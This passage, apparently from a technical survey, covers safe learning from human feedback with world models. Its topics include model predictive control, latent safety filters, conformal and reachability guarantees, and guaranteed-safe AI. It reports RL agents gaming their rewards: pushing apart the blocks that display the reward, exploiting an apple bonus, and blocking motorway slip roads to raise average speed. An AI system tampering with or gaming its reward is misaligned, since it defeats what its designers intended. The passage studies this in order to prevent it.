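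| PRESA | Learned through the policy | Learned through the policy | No | Comparisons and safety labels, from a program or people | DSRL and highway driving | Over the limit in 7 of 38 tasks; 15% of drives unsafe in the human test |
| PREFINE | Built into the original policy | Both known, used to sort recordings | No | Safe and unsafe recordings | DSRL | Over the limit in 1 of 12 tasks |

The violation figures are not directly comparable because the tasks, limits and amounts of data differ.

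### Whether to keep safety separate

The main argument for a separate constraint is that an operator can decide how much risk to accept without deciding how many points an accident is worth. The limit also stays the same when the reward changes. With DROPJ's weights, an operator has to run the agent to find out how many accidents a setting allows.

This advantage depends on a limit that people can interpret, such as a maximum number of collisions or a minimum share of safe trajectories. In PbCRL, the limit is always 0 on a learned scale, and the labels determine what it means in practice. Lowering it to −1 would make the agent more cautious, but nobody could predict how many collisions that would prevent.

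Learning a separate cost also adds a second model that can be wrong. In the Button task, the agent trained with Safe RLHF's cost learning satisfied its learned constraint, with a predicted cost of −0.5, but its true cost exceeded the limit by almost 11. Its cost model had classified 82% of trajectories correctly, slightly more than PbCRL's 80%. Accuracy on labelled data is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a cost model, as Tien and colleagues found for reward models.

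In a shorter conference version of their paper, Gong and colleagues add that constrained training is unstable in long control tasks. Li and colleagues' results show that it can be sensitive to the weight of a single loss term. They added a term to PbCRL's loss that rewards variation in the predicted costs, because a nearly flat cost gives the policy little guidance. With a suitable weight, the term raised the return in the Goal task from 20.7 to 23.4. A weight ten times larger reduced the return to 6.5 and pushed the average cost over the limit.

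An agent with no simulator and no written reward could run the Lagrangian updates safely in a learned world model. DROPJ already collects answers about whether each clip is safe, and these could train a cost model for a separate constraint. None of the six methods does this. The multiplier would not raise the penalty for accidents that the world model fails to predict.

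## Choosing actions with the learned models

After training, ReQueST and DROPJ choose actions by *model predictive control* (MPC), using the world model to simulate plans and the reward model to score them.

### How the controller plans

In DROPJ, the encoder turns the current camera image into a latent state z, and the program combines it with the memory h of the steps so far. It then generates 15 action sequences, each 15 steps long. The world model predicts the states that each sequence would lead to, and the reward model scores every step. The total for sequence i is

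Gᵢ = Σₜ r̂(hᵢₜ, zᵢₜ, aᵢₜ),

where r̂ is the learned reward. The car carries out the first four actions of the sequence with the highest total, and the program plans again from a new camera image.

Some of the sequences Kazantzidis and colleagues used are fixed plans, such as driving straight, turning while accelerating, and braking. The others combine two stages at random, such as ten steps of turning left followed by five steps of driving straight.

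Suppose the car is approaching a right-hand bend. If it drives straight on, the reward model gives 0.2 for each of the first eight steps and −0.6 for each of the next seven, which are on the grass, for a total of −2.6. Braking scores 0. Driving straight for five steps and then turning right for ten scores 5 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.15 = 2.5, so the controller chooses this plan and carries out its first four steps. If the plans covered only five steps, driving straight on and turning later would both score 1.0, and the controller could not distinguish them. Longer plans let the controller detect dangers earlier, but they rely on less accurate predictions.

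Rahtz and colleagues used the same procedure in the arena with apples, but with a much larger search.

| | DROPJ in Car Racing | 3D arena |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences per plan | 15 | 128 |
| Steps per sequence | 15 | 100 |
| Steps carried out before replanning | 4 | 50 |
| Discount factor | None | 0.99 |
| Typical sequence | One or two stages of steering, accelerating or braking | Turn for a random time, then walk forward |

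Each plan in the arena required 12,800 predicted steps, compared with 225 in DROPJ. The arena's reward model also took images as input, so the program had to decode every predicted state into an image. With 50 machines in parallel, an episode of about 15 seconds took about 15 minutes to run. The delay between movements would be too long for a real robot.

Replanning only after every 50 actions reduces the computation needed for planning, but the agent cannot react to anything new during those actions, which take just under a second at the arena's speed. DROPJ replans more often, which leaves less time for errors to grow. Replanning every three steps instead of four made little difference for most of the methods in the study.

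### Planning compared with a trained policy

The agent could instead use reinforcement learning to train a policy inside the world model with the learned reward, then deploy it in the real environment. Kazantzidis and colleagues chose MPC because it needs no further training and tends to work efficiently in practice. Neither they nor Rahtz and colleagues compared the two approaches.

A trained policy and model predictive control (MPC) differ mainly in when the computation happens. Training a policy takes many simulated steps, but the policy can then choose an action almost immediately. MPC needs no such training but has to simulate its options throughout the task. MPC can also use a new reward model at once, whereas a policy would need more training. This helped Kazantzidis and colleagues compare many combinations of justification weights.

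A policy can also learn to avoid a danger beyond the end of a 15-step plan, such as a dead end in which the car cannot turn round. But training a policy searches through far more behaviour than DROPJ's controller does, so the policy is more likely to exploit errors in the models, as Ha and Schmidhuber's agents did in Doom.

### Results in the arena

Rahtz and colleagues tested their agent in two dangerous versions of the arena, each in three sizes. For each one they trained three reward models and ran each model five times for 100 episodes.

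In the version without walls, the agent ate two of the three apples on average and rarely fell off the edge. An agent that moved at random ate one apple on average and fell in about half of its episodes, so the arena was not safe by default. The model-free agent ate all three, but only after falling more than 900 times.

ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than model-free training, depending on the size of the arena. Nearly all of ReQueST's falls happened while people were making the recordings, so more careful recording could have reduced the total further.

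The second version tested whether an agent would tamper with its own reward. The game showed the reward through the distance between two red blocks. A distance of about one metre meant a reward of 0, and the game signalled a reward of r by moving one block r metres further away. If the agent pushed that block, the game corrected its position at the next step, but pushing the other block left the reward wrong until the end of the episode.

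The model-free agent learned to push the blocks as far apart as possible. This kept its reward at the maximum without any apples, so eating one no longer changed the reward, and the agent barely learned the intended task. ReQueST was the only method in the study that learned the task, because its reward came from people's sketches and not from the blocks. Its agent still touched blocks more often than it fell off the edge in the other version, mainly because the blocks were hard to avoid in the smaller arenas.

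This is good evidence that a reward model can prevent a kind of tampering that people recognise. However, the researchers knew about the danger in advance and told the contractors to penalise it. The same agent also exploited the programmed bonus for eating apples, which was still open to manipulation after the reward was separated from the environment.

### Failures after the environment changes

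When an MPC agent fails, the cause may be the world model, the reward model or the search. To find out which, an engineer can compare the predicted images with those the camera later recorded. If they differ, the world model was wrong. If they match but a bad plan received the highest score, the reward model was wrong. If both models were right, the search probably never generated a good plan.

Rahtz and colleagues blamed the world model for the flickering apples and the reward model for the agent ignoring a visible apple. Other cases were harder to classify because errors in the pictures also affected the predicted reward.

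The last column of the table lists likely causes for the effects that Kazantzidis and colleagues saw when they changed Car Racing after training. They named a likely cause only for the changed colours and the missing obstacles. The other causes are inferences from the kind of change.

| Change | Effect on driving | Most likely cause of any failure |
|---|---|---|
| Track driven in the opposite direction | Still successful | – |
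| Wider road | Little change | – |
| Narrower road | With plain comparisons, the car left the road until the researchers adjusted the planner; with DROPJ, it tried to stay on | Search |
| Larger car, which handles differently | Slightly worse | World model |
| New colour for either grass or road | Still competitive | – |
| New colours for both | Much worse | Reward model |
| No obstacles, after training with them | Good, with a few steps on the grass | World model |

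Adjusting the planner was enough on the narrow road, so the learned models were still usable. The car needs more precise steering there, and fifteen sequences may not include the right movement, so the search needs separate attention.

The larger car mainly changes the dynamics. The road looks the same, so the reward model should still recognise it, but the world model predicts how the old car would have moved. In the test without obstacles, the researchers suspected that the world model drew or predicted the kerb inaccurately.

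The cause of the failure with the two colours is less certain. Kazantzidis and colleagues blame the reward model's reliance on grey and green, but the encoder had also never seen the new colours and may have produced a misleading latent state. Decoding that state into a picture would help to identify the cause. If the picture showed the road and grass in the right places, the reward model would be the more likely cause. This would help to decide whether to collect new recordings to repair the world model or new human judgements to repair the reward model.

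### Why the best plan often looks too good

The predicted return of the chosen plan tends to be too high, even when predictions are right on average. A plan can have the highest predicted return because it is good or because the models overestimate it, and choosing the maximum favours both kinds of plan. Decision analysts call this the *optimiser's curse*.

Suppose 15 plans are equally good, and each predicted return has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest is about 1.7 standard deviations above zero on average. The predicted return of the plan with the highest prediction is then almost 9 points too high on average. With 128 plans, the overestimate grows to about 13 points. Real plans often share some steps, so their errors are similar and the overestimate is smaller.

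For safety, a single missed danger can matter more than the average error. Suppose 100 of 128 plans lead over an edge, and the world model has a 1% chance of missing the edge in each one. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one deadly plan looks safe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With ten deadly plans, it is about 10%. A larger search therefore increases the chance of finding a dangerous plan that the models misjudge, as well as the chance of finding a good one.

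*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car had to avoid two areas, but the recordings never showed it entering one of them. When the researchers simulated a drive into that area, the model predicted that the car would suddenly jump to a safe place. A planner would treat this impossible jump as a safe route.

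Frequent replanning corrects many errors because each new plan starts from a real image, but it cannot help if the first few actions make an accident unavoidable.

### Penalising disagreement between models

One remedy is the penalty that Sim-OPRL, the method of Pace and colleagues, applies where several world models disagree, usually because the recordings do not cover the situation. In MPC, the program would subtract the disagreement u from the reward at each step of a plan:

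Gᵢ = Σₜ [r̂(hᵢₜ, zᵢₜ, aᵢₜ) − w uᵢₜ],

where w sets the degree of caution.

Suppose a shortcut has a predicted return of 12 and a total disagreement of 5, while the ordinary route has 9 and 1. With w = 1, their scores are 7 and 8, so the planner takes the ordinary route. But if the models overestimated the shortcut even more and predicted 15 with the same disagreement, its score would be 10 and the planner would choose it. A large enough error can outweigh any fixed penalty, and the more the models overestimate a plan's return, the more likely the planner is to choose it.

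Designers also have to distinguish ignorance from chance. If another car is equally likely to turn left or right, every model may correctly predict both outcomes. The predictions are spread out, but more data would not make them more certain. Seo and colleagues therefore measure

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Like ReQueST's measure of disagreement, u is 0 when all the predictions are identical, however wide they are. The researchers use a version of entropy that a program can calculate directly for bell curves.

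One way to check a finished world model is to train a group of smaller networks to predict its next latent state, rather than training several complete world models. However, the smaller networks may not be uncertain about the same predictions as the world model, and they can agree on a wrong prediction, particularly if the recordings misrepresent a danger.

DROPJ trains three reward networks but only one world model. Disagreement among the reward networks can reveal uncertainty about the value of a predicted state, but it would not show that the state is impossible. For example, if the world model wrongly predicts that the car jumps safely across the grass, all three networks may agree, correctly, that the predicted car is now on the road.

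### Filters that override dangerous actions

A *safety filter* checks the action that a controller proposes and replaces it if it would make an accident unavoidable, whereas a penalty changes the score of a plan. The filter can work with any controller, including a person operating a robot remotely.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built such a filter from a world model. They first train a classifier ℓ(z) on labelled images, so that it is negative for a visible failure, such as a spilled bag, and positive otherwise. They then use *reachability analysis*, a method from control theory for finding the states from which failure is unavoidable. It calculates a value V for each state:

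V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)},

where z′ is the next state after action a. The value is the worst safety score that lies ahead if the robot always takes the safest action. A negative value means that the robot will fail whatever it does.

Suppose a robot has pulled an open bag of sweets upwards too sharply. Nothing has fallen out yet, so ℓ is 1, but every available action leads to a state with a value of −0.5 or lower. V is then at most −0.5, which means a spill is already unavoidable. If lowering the bag led to a state with a value of 0.4, V would be 0.4 and the robot could still prevent the spill. Because the formula keeps the lowest score instead of adding the scores up, later success cannot compensate for a failure.

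The researchers cannot calculate V exactly for images, so they train one network to estimate it and another, the safety policy, to choose the safest action. They train both inside the world model. During use, the world model predicts the state after the proposed action. If the estimated V of that state is above a small positive threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise it carries out the safety policy's action.

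Nakamura and colleagues first tested whether working from images makes the filter less reliable. In a simulated driving task with a known correct answer, they started the car in 250 states from which it could still avoid an obstacle. The policy trained on images kept the car safe in 240 cases, compared with 246 for a policy given the car's exact position. But when the recordings contained no right turns, the filter wrongly classified a collision as unavoidable in states where only a right turn could prevent it.

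In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over, though it was allowed to touch and tilt them. In one example, the filter predicted at step 14 that the red blocks would fall, while the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

The robot knocked over a red block in 36% of 50 runs without the filter and 20% with it. In all the other runs with the filter, it finished the task. The difference of eight runs could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.12). An alternative filter that estimated the risk of failure was harder to adjust. Failures occurred in 28% of runs with a risk threshold of 0.1 and 22% with a threshold of 0.05, but the stricter setting also left the task unfinished in 70% of runs.

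The experiment with a real robot used an open bag of Skittles. The researchers trained the world model on 1,000 recordings of random movement, 150 of safe lifting and 150 of spills, and labelled the failures by hand. When a person operating the arm tried to jerk the bag up by its closed end, the filter stopped the movement. The filter slowed the arm when the person swung the bag from side to side, and did not intervene when they lifted it by the open end.

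The same filter was then applied to an automatic policy that had learned to lift bags by the closed end. The bags used in its training had been sealed inside, so no sweets had fallen out. The filter cut the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, which corresponds to a fall from 11 to 4 out of 15 (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.03). The remaining spills were also smaller, and all but one lost less than 5% of the bag's contents. A policy trained on good demonstrations handled bags as carefully with the filter as without it, so the filter did not hinder good behaviour.

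A filter like this could check the actions that DROPJ's controller chooses. ReQueST's labels for individual steps could train the classifier directly, but DROPJ's answers show only that a clip contains something unsafe, so people would also have to mark the frames in which it happens. The filter's world model would need recordings from which it can learn to predict the danger, and spilled sweets are much easier to record than collisions.

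### When the filter's world model is wrong

The filter depends on the same kind of prediction as the planner. If the world model wrongly predicts that the car will jump out of danger, the filter may allow the action. Seo and colleagues therefore extended the method with their measure of disagreement, u. Their filter, UNISafe, treats a state as a failure if the classifier labels it an accident or if u exceeds a limit. It therefore avoids actions that lead to known accidents or to states where the models' predictions are too uncertain.

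They set the limit with separate recordings, so that few familiar movements exceed it. This controls false alarms but does not guarantee that the filter detects every danger. In a simulated driving test, the recordings never showed the car in the forbidden area. With the calculated limit, the filter rejected 95% of the unsafe states and accepted 93% of the safe ones. Raising the limit by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it rejected to 43%. Lowering it by 0.3 made the filter reject 15% of the safe states.

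Checking whether the predicted state looked familiar worked much worse, recognising only 56% of the unsafe states. A hallucinating world model often returns to a familiar scene, as with the jumping car. The filter has to check the transition between states, because each state may look normal by itself.

The researchers also tested a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table shows the results of 1,000 runs.

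| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe, without separating ignorance from chance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe, with the measure u | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Adding the limit on disagreement reduced failures from 30% to 20%, but also made the filter replace about five times as many actions. The simpler measure of uncertainty led to slightly fewer failures but many more unfinished tasks. When the researchers instead trained the filter with two methods that lower its estimates without measuring uncertainty, the robot failed more often, in 33% of runs with one method and 41% with the other.

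They also had a real robot play Jenga, which involves removing blocks from a tower without making it collapse. They trained the world model on 720 recordings, 90 of which ended in a collapse. They then replayed 50 sequences of movements that had previously brought the tower down. The tower collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the filter based only on the recorded failures. Jenga is a suitable test for a filter because the recordings lacked most of the ways a tower can fall.

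### Later filter designs

Newer filters address other sources of error. After training, a user can give the *AnySafe* (2025) filter an image of what the robot must avoid. The filter treats predicted latent states as failures if they are similar enough to that image. *When World Models Lie* (2026) develops a safety analysis that adapts when the world model's predictions are wrong.

A more basic problem is that the latent state may omit the danger. A world model trained to reproduce images may leave out a small pothole, and no classifier that works on its latent state can then detect it. Measuring disagreement between predictors may not help either, because they all receive the same incomplete state.

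*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three ways to use safety labels in a visual navigation task: training a classifier on a finished world model, including the labels in the world model's training, and training a separate encoder only on the labels. A classifier added afterwards is the easiest to combine with DROPJ, but it misses the same hazards as the planner. Including the labels in the world model's training could make it preserve small hazards, though people would have to label real recordings before judging any imagined clips. A separate encoder could detect a pothole in the current camera image even if the world model failed to represent it, and would leave the planner's model unchanged.

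## What can be guaranteed about safety

Filters and cautious planners can reduce accidents, but they do not show how many accidents remain. Papers on learned agents use "safe" to make at least four different claims.

| Claim | What supports it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No violations while the agent learns | A count | Accidents while people make recordings or tune the agent |
| Few violations in tests | A sample of episodes | Rare accidents and unfamiliar situations |
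| A bound that holds with a stated probability | A theorem about random data | The data or the people do not fit the assumptions |
| A proof for every situation in a model | Mathematics | The real environment differs from the model |

DROPJ's Theorem 1 supports none of these, because it describes a bias in training and sets no limit on accidents.

### Counting violations during training

Kazantzidis and colleagues describe DROPJ as "completely safe during training", but they count only the agent's violations, not the deliberate unsafe driving in the recordings. If 1% of the 600,000 recorded steps in Car Racing were on the grass, the recordings would contain 6,000 violations, or 12% of the roughly 50,000 that DrQ-v2 committed while learning in the game.

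Contractors' mistakes caused all of ReQueST's violations during training in the arena. Rahtz and colleagues made little effort to prevent these mistakes, and they suggest rewarding contractors for being careful. They also point out that using recordings of people doing their ordinary work would cause no additional accidents. Such recordings can be made for driving, but not for a new machine that nobody operates yet.

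Neither count includes the tests that researchers ran to choose settings. Rahtz and colleagues chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the arena, and their total omits any falls in those runs, as well as the falls from tuning the model-free agent. For DROPJ, the researchers tested sixteen combinations of justification weights, each for ten episodes of 1,000 steps. The sixteen published grass rates add up to 4.78, so these tests involved about 48,000 steps on the grass, almost as many as DrQ-v2's training. An operator who accepts the recommended weights can skip this search, but one with a new set of hazards may have to repeat it.

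Judging imagined clips can also cause some harm. During one round of feedback in the arena study, contractors reported mild motion sickness caused by interface delays.

Some methods guarantee that the agent commits no violations while it learns in the real environment, but they need more information at the start. Rahtz and colleagues mention one by Luo and Ma (2021), which begins with a trivial but safe policy and gradually allows it to do more. Its guarantee covers only unsafe states the user specified in advance.

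### How much a clean test shows

Suppose an agent has the same probability p of a violation in every episode, and the episodes are independent. It will then complete n episodes without a violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this the upper 95% confidence limit.

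| Episodes without a violation | Violation rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The DROPJ model trained on the second annotator's answers had a grass rate of zero in its ten test episodes, but up to 26% of its episodes could still include some driving on the grass. The ten episodes contain 10,000 steps, but these are not 10,000 separate tests, because a car in the middle of a straight road at one step is almost certain to be on the road at the next.

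Choosing the best of several models makes a clean record less informative. Suppose sixteen models all have a 10% chance of a violation per episode. Each has a 35% chance of completing ten clean episodes, so at least one of them almost certainly will (99.9%). A researcher who picks that model and reports the same ten episodes will make it look safer than the others when it is not. Testing the chosen model on new episodes avoids this problem.

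Rahtz and colleagues tested far more, with fifteen runs of 100 episodes for each version of the arena. However, they report the median and the middle half of the runs, so falls in the three worst runs might not show. The fifteen runs also share one world model and three reward models, so they give good evidence about those models but less about newly trained ones.

Testing also takes many episodes when accidents are rare. Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 episodes contain an accident takes about 3,000 episodes without one, and a single accident raises the number to about 4,700. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the first 3,000 episodes will cause three accidents on average, so measuring the rate in a dangerous task would mean accepting that harm. The result would also apply only to conditions like those in the test, so it would be little evidence of safety on a new road or in different weather.

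### From prediction errors to accident rates

If the size of the world model's errors were known, a developer could avoid real tests by counting safety violations in the model. The *total variation distance* measures these errors as the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real environment give to the same event. If this distance is at most ε at every step, the predicted probability of a violation within H steps differs from the real probability by at most Hε.

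To see why, suppose the real environment and the world model run side by side with the same policy and starting state. While both are in the same state, their random outcomes can be paired so that the next states differ with probability at most ε. The two runs therefore separate within H steps with probability at most Hε. If they never separate, either both contain a violation or neither does.

With ε = 0.001, the predicted risk over 50 steps is wrong by at most 0.05. If the model predicts no accidents, the real risk is at most 5%. Over a full Car Racing episode of 1,000 steps, the bound Hε is 1, which is true of any probability. A slightly sharper bound, 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ, gives 63%, which is also too loose to be useful. To limit the error to 1% over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be 0.00001.

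Frequent replanning improves the driving but not this bound. If the car replans every four steps, each plan adds at most 4ε to the error. An episode contains 250 such plans, so the bound is still 1,000ε.

The larger difficulty is that nobody knows ε. Developers measure a world model's error on recordings held out of training, usually as an average difference between pixels. This average can be small even when the error is large in a few situations. If the model is perfect in 99% of recorded situations and has an error of 0.1 in the remaining 1%, the average is 0.001. For an agent that spends all its time in that 1%, the bound over 50 steps would be 50 × 0.1 = 5, which is too large to guarantee anything.

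A pixel error also cannot be converted into a total variation distance. The arena's world model predicts one exact image. If the real image differs by a single shade in one pixel, the two have no outcome in common and the distance is 1, its maximum. The distance between the predicted car and the real one is a more useful measure for images, but a bound based on it must allow for small errors that grow. If each step adds 1 millimetre of error and enlarges the existing error by 10%, the total is about 3 centimetres after 15 steps and 1.16 metres after 50.

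The average error bounds the error in the predicted risk if the agent stays close to the recorded behaviour. Let H be the number of steps, and let C be the largest ratio between how often the agent visits a state and action and how often the recordings contain them. The error in the predicted risk is then at most H × C × (average error). With C = 20 and an average error of 0.001, it could be as large as 0.3 over just 15 steps. If the agent does something that the recordings never contain, C is infinite and the formula gives no bound.

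### What coverage can guarantee

The ratio C is called a *concentrability coefficient*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises how it limits learning from recordings that include rewards. If C is finite for the best policy, a method can come as close to that policy as desired, given enough data, but if C is infinite, no method can guarantee anything better than the recorded behaviour.

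The requirements are stricter when people supply comparisons instead of rewards. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) analyses a setting close to that of DROPJ, with recorded trajectories, comparisons between pairs of them and unknown dynamics. Its algorithm, FREEHAND, fits a reward model and a dynamics model to the data. It then keeps every model that fits almost as well and chooses the policy that does best under its least favourable combination of these models. Because comparisons determine only differences in reward, FREEHAND measures each policy against a reference, such as the recorded behaviour.

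The researchers prove that, with high probability, the policy's return falls short of a target policy's return by at most

κC_r √(G_r/N) + H r_max C_P √(G_P/N).

N is the number of compared pairs, H is the number of steps and r_max is the largest possible return. C_r measures how well the data cover the target policy for learning the reward, and C_P measures the same for learning the dynamics. G_r and G_P grow with the variety of candidate models and with the required confidence. Halving the shortfall takes four times as much data.

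When people almost always give the same answer, each answer reveals little about the size of the difference in return. The factor κ captures this problem. For the Bradley-Terry model, κ = 2 + eʳ + e⁻ʳ, where r is r_max. It is about 22 for a largest return of 3 and 150 for 5, so the reward part of the bound needs 46 times as many comparisons in the second case. DROPJ's safety label of 1 pushes returns apart without limit, into the range where this theory requires the most data.

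Imagined trajectories improve only one of the two coverage terms. A person who drives onto the grass in the world model improves the coverage for learning the reward, at no risk. But the coverage for learning the dynamics depends on real recordings, so more driving in the simulator cannot correct its wrong predictions about a hazard.

The theorem does not apply to DROPJ, which plans with its fitted models instead of the least favourable ones. Sim-OPRL's caution is closer to the theory. Zhan and colleagues note that their planning step is computationally hard in general and suggest an approximation for practical use. They also assume that the true reward and dynamics are among the models considered, and that people answer according to a known formula.

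Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee concerns the average return. If an accident lowers the return by 10 points, a policy that falls short by only 1 point on average could still have an accident in one episode out of ten.

### Whole trajectories and single steps

Comparisons of whole trajectories create a further difficulty. Suppose that at each of 20 steps, the recorded driver chose the right action half the time. Every single step has good coverage, with C = 2, but the complete sequence of right actions appears in only one of every 2²⁰ (about a million) recordings. Zhan and colleagues prove that if the data cover only the single steps, then for any method and any number of comparisons, there is a task on which the method fails by a substantial margin.

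One way they found around this is to ask people to compare single actions. Under some further conditions, the data then need to cover only single states and actions. But the person has to judge each action by how well the episode would go if the agent acted perfectly afterwards, which few people could do for a steering command in the middle of a bend.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a more favourable result for trajectory comparisons. Its guarantee only requires that the data cover the individual states and actions the best policy visits, and that the comparisons meet conditions on how much they reveal. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier proof, since Zhan and colleagues had said that additional assumptions might remove the difficulty. Even under the newer analysis, learning may be intractable when the goal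 is not a simple sum over steps. Avoiding collisions altogether could be such a goal, because a second collision does not change whether the trajectory failed.

### Low error and high regret

*Regret* is the difference between the return of the best policy and that of the policy the agent follows. A reward model with a low average error does not guarantee low regret.

Suppose 1% of the recorded steps are near a cliff, where the reward model predicts 1 but the true reward is 0. The model is correct everywhere else, so its average error is 0.01. If the best safe behaviour scores 0.9 per step, an agent that maximises the learned reward will go to the cliff and stay there. Its regret is then 0.9 per step, the largest possible. If only 0.1% of the recorded steps were near the cliff, the average error would fall to 0.001, but the regret would stay the same.

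Fluri and colleagues prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that a sufficiently low error in the learned reward function guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error there are plausible datasets with which the agent can still do very badly. To decide whether an error of 0.001 is low enough in the cliff example, the developer would have to know how rarely the recordings show the cliff. Fluri and colleagues found similar problems even when training penalises the agent for departing from a reference policy.

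Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that more comparisons do not necessarily help. The usual procedure fits the most likely reward and then chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. In some tasks, its expected shortfall stays at 0.1 or more however many comparisons people supply. This can happen when almost all the comparisons are between actions A and B, and action C appears only once. If C wins that comparison by luck, its fitted reward is very high, and further comparisons of A and B will not correct it. Zhu and colleagues also proved that, under suitable coverage, the shortfall shrinks to zero as comparisons accumulate if the program reduces the scores of rarely compared actions.

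### Staying close to known behaviour

Another kind of guarantee limits how far the agent may depart from a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the learned reward has a correlation of r with the true reward while the base policy is in control. They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [predicted gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the reward per step. χ² measures how much the new policy's behaviour differs from the base policy's. For each combination of situation and action, the ratio is how often it occurs under the new policy divided by how often it occurs under the base policy. χ² is the average of this ratio under the new policy, minus 1.

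Suppose r is 0.8 and the predicted gain is 1.5. If the new policy consists entirely of behaviour that made up 20% of the base policy, that behaviour is now five times as common, so χ² is 4. The true gain is at least (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8, or about 0.4. If the behaviour made up only 4% of the base policy, χ² is 24 and the true gain is only guaranteed to be at least −1.8, so the new policy could be much worse than the old one despite the same predicted gain.

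Laidlaw and colleagues tested this idea in several simulators. In one, self-driving cars were supposed to improve traffic flow but were rewarded for high average speed. They learned to block the motorway's slip roads, which kept motorway traffic moving fast by leaving other cars stuck waiting to join. The true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. With the χ² penalty, it rose to −1,150.

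The penalty has to compare the situations the policies reach as well as the actions they choose. A small change in steering at one bend can lead a car into places the base policy never visits. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on differences in action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement. Methods such as PRESA and PREFINE compare policies through their action probabilities, so the theorem that guarantees improvement does not apply to them.

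The guarantee has two practical weaknesses. Nobody can calculate r without knowing the true reward, although people's judgements of ordinary behaviour could provide an estimate. The guarantee is also relative to the base policy, so if that policy has accidents, an improved policy may have them too.

A developer can also limit the amount of optimisation. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, 2023) shows that maximising an imperfect reward often improves the true return up to a point and then reduces it. The paper derives a rule for stopping before that point, with a bound on the return that the agent gives up. DROPJ's search over only fifteen plans has a similar effect, but its developers did not use such a bound to choose that number.

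### What conformal methods prove

*Conformal prediction* uses past errors to set a limit that new errors will rarely exceed, without assuming anything about how the model works. Suppose a developer has 99 recorded drives that were not used for training. For each drive, the developer measures the largest distance between the car's predicted and real positions. If a new drive comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th among the 100 errors. It therefore has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th smallest recorded error.

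If the car's predicted position stays within 0.8 metres of its real position in at least 95% of drives, a planner could keep the predicted car at least 0.8 metres from every obstacle. The real car would then avoid the obstacles in at least 95% of drives. This guarantee applies to the real environment even if the world model is poor, because a poor model leads to a wider margin.

The guarantee requires the new drive to come from the same source as the recorded ones. A planner that chooses its own actions breaks this condition, especially if it tends to select plans whose results the model overestimates. The developer would have to record new drives with the finished planner, including the safety margin, and recheck the errors, but those drives would carry the risk that the guarantee is meant to control.

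What the limit applies to matters just as much. Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, uses a conformal method to set its limit on the disagreement between models, so its guarantee covers false alarms but not missed dangers.

### What reachability proves

Reachability analysis can give a stronger guarantee, which covers every situation in a model and has no time limit. For example, a car that drives straight towards a wall at v metres per second and can slow down by b metres per second every second needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. At 10 metres per second with b = 5, this is 10 metres. A filter that always brakes before the distance falls to 10 metres will prevent any collision at that speed, whatever the planner proposes.

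This proof is about the formula. On a wet road, b might be only 4, and the car would need 12.5 metres to stop, so it would hit the wall even though the proof contained no error. An engineer can repeat the calculation for every value of b from 4 to 6 to get a proof that covers both roads. But somebody still has to justify the claim that b never falls below 4, which is false on ice.

The guarantee is weaker still for filters that work from camera images, such as the one by Nakamura and colleagues, because the world model, the failure classifier and the estimate of which states are safe are all learned. In theory, the filter should work if all three are exact, but the evidence that it works in practice comes from tests, which have the usual statistical limits.

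### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes making proofs about models the basis of AI safety in general. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. The proof may also show that the probability of harm is below a stated limit.

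The main argument for proving safety is that testing cannot rule out rare disasters. Excluding a failure rate of one in a million would take about 3 million episodes without a failure, and the first failure might be unacceptable. A proof covers cases that nobody thought to test. It also makes the assumptions explicit, so outsiders can dispute the world model or the specification without understanding the agent. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how thoroughly people can check them, and a black-box simulator learned from data, like the one in DROPJ, ranks low.

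Andrew Dickson argues against the programme in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). In his view, proofs apply to systems of symbols, and any guarantee about the physical world will cover only a rough approximation of it. The wet road is a simple example of this gap. A robot that works among people would need a model of how they react to it, which is far harder to write or check than a formula for braking.

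The specification is also difficult to write. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints merely replace the problem of designing a reward with that of designing the constraints. If engineers could define every unsafe state, they would have much less reason to learn from human judgement. The specification could instead be learned from people's answers, but the proof would then rely on a specification that includes their mistakes.

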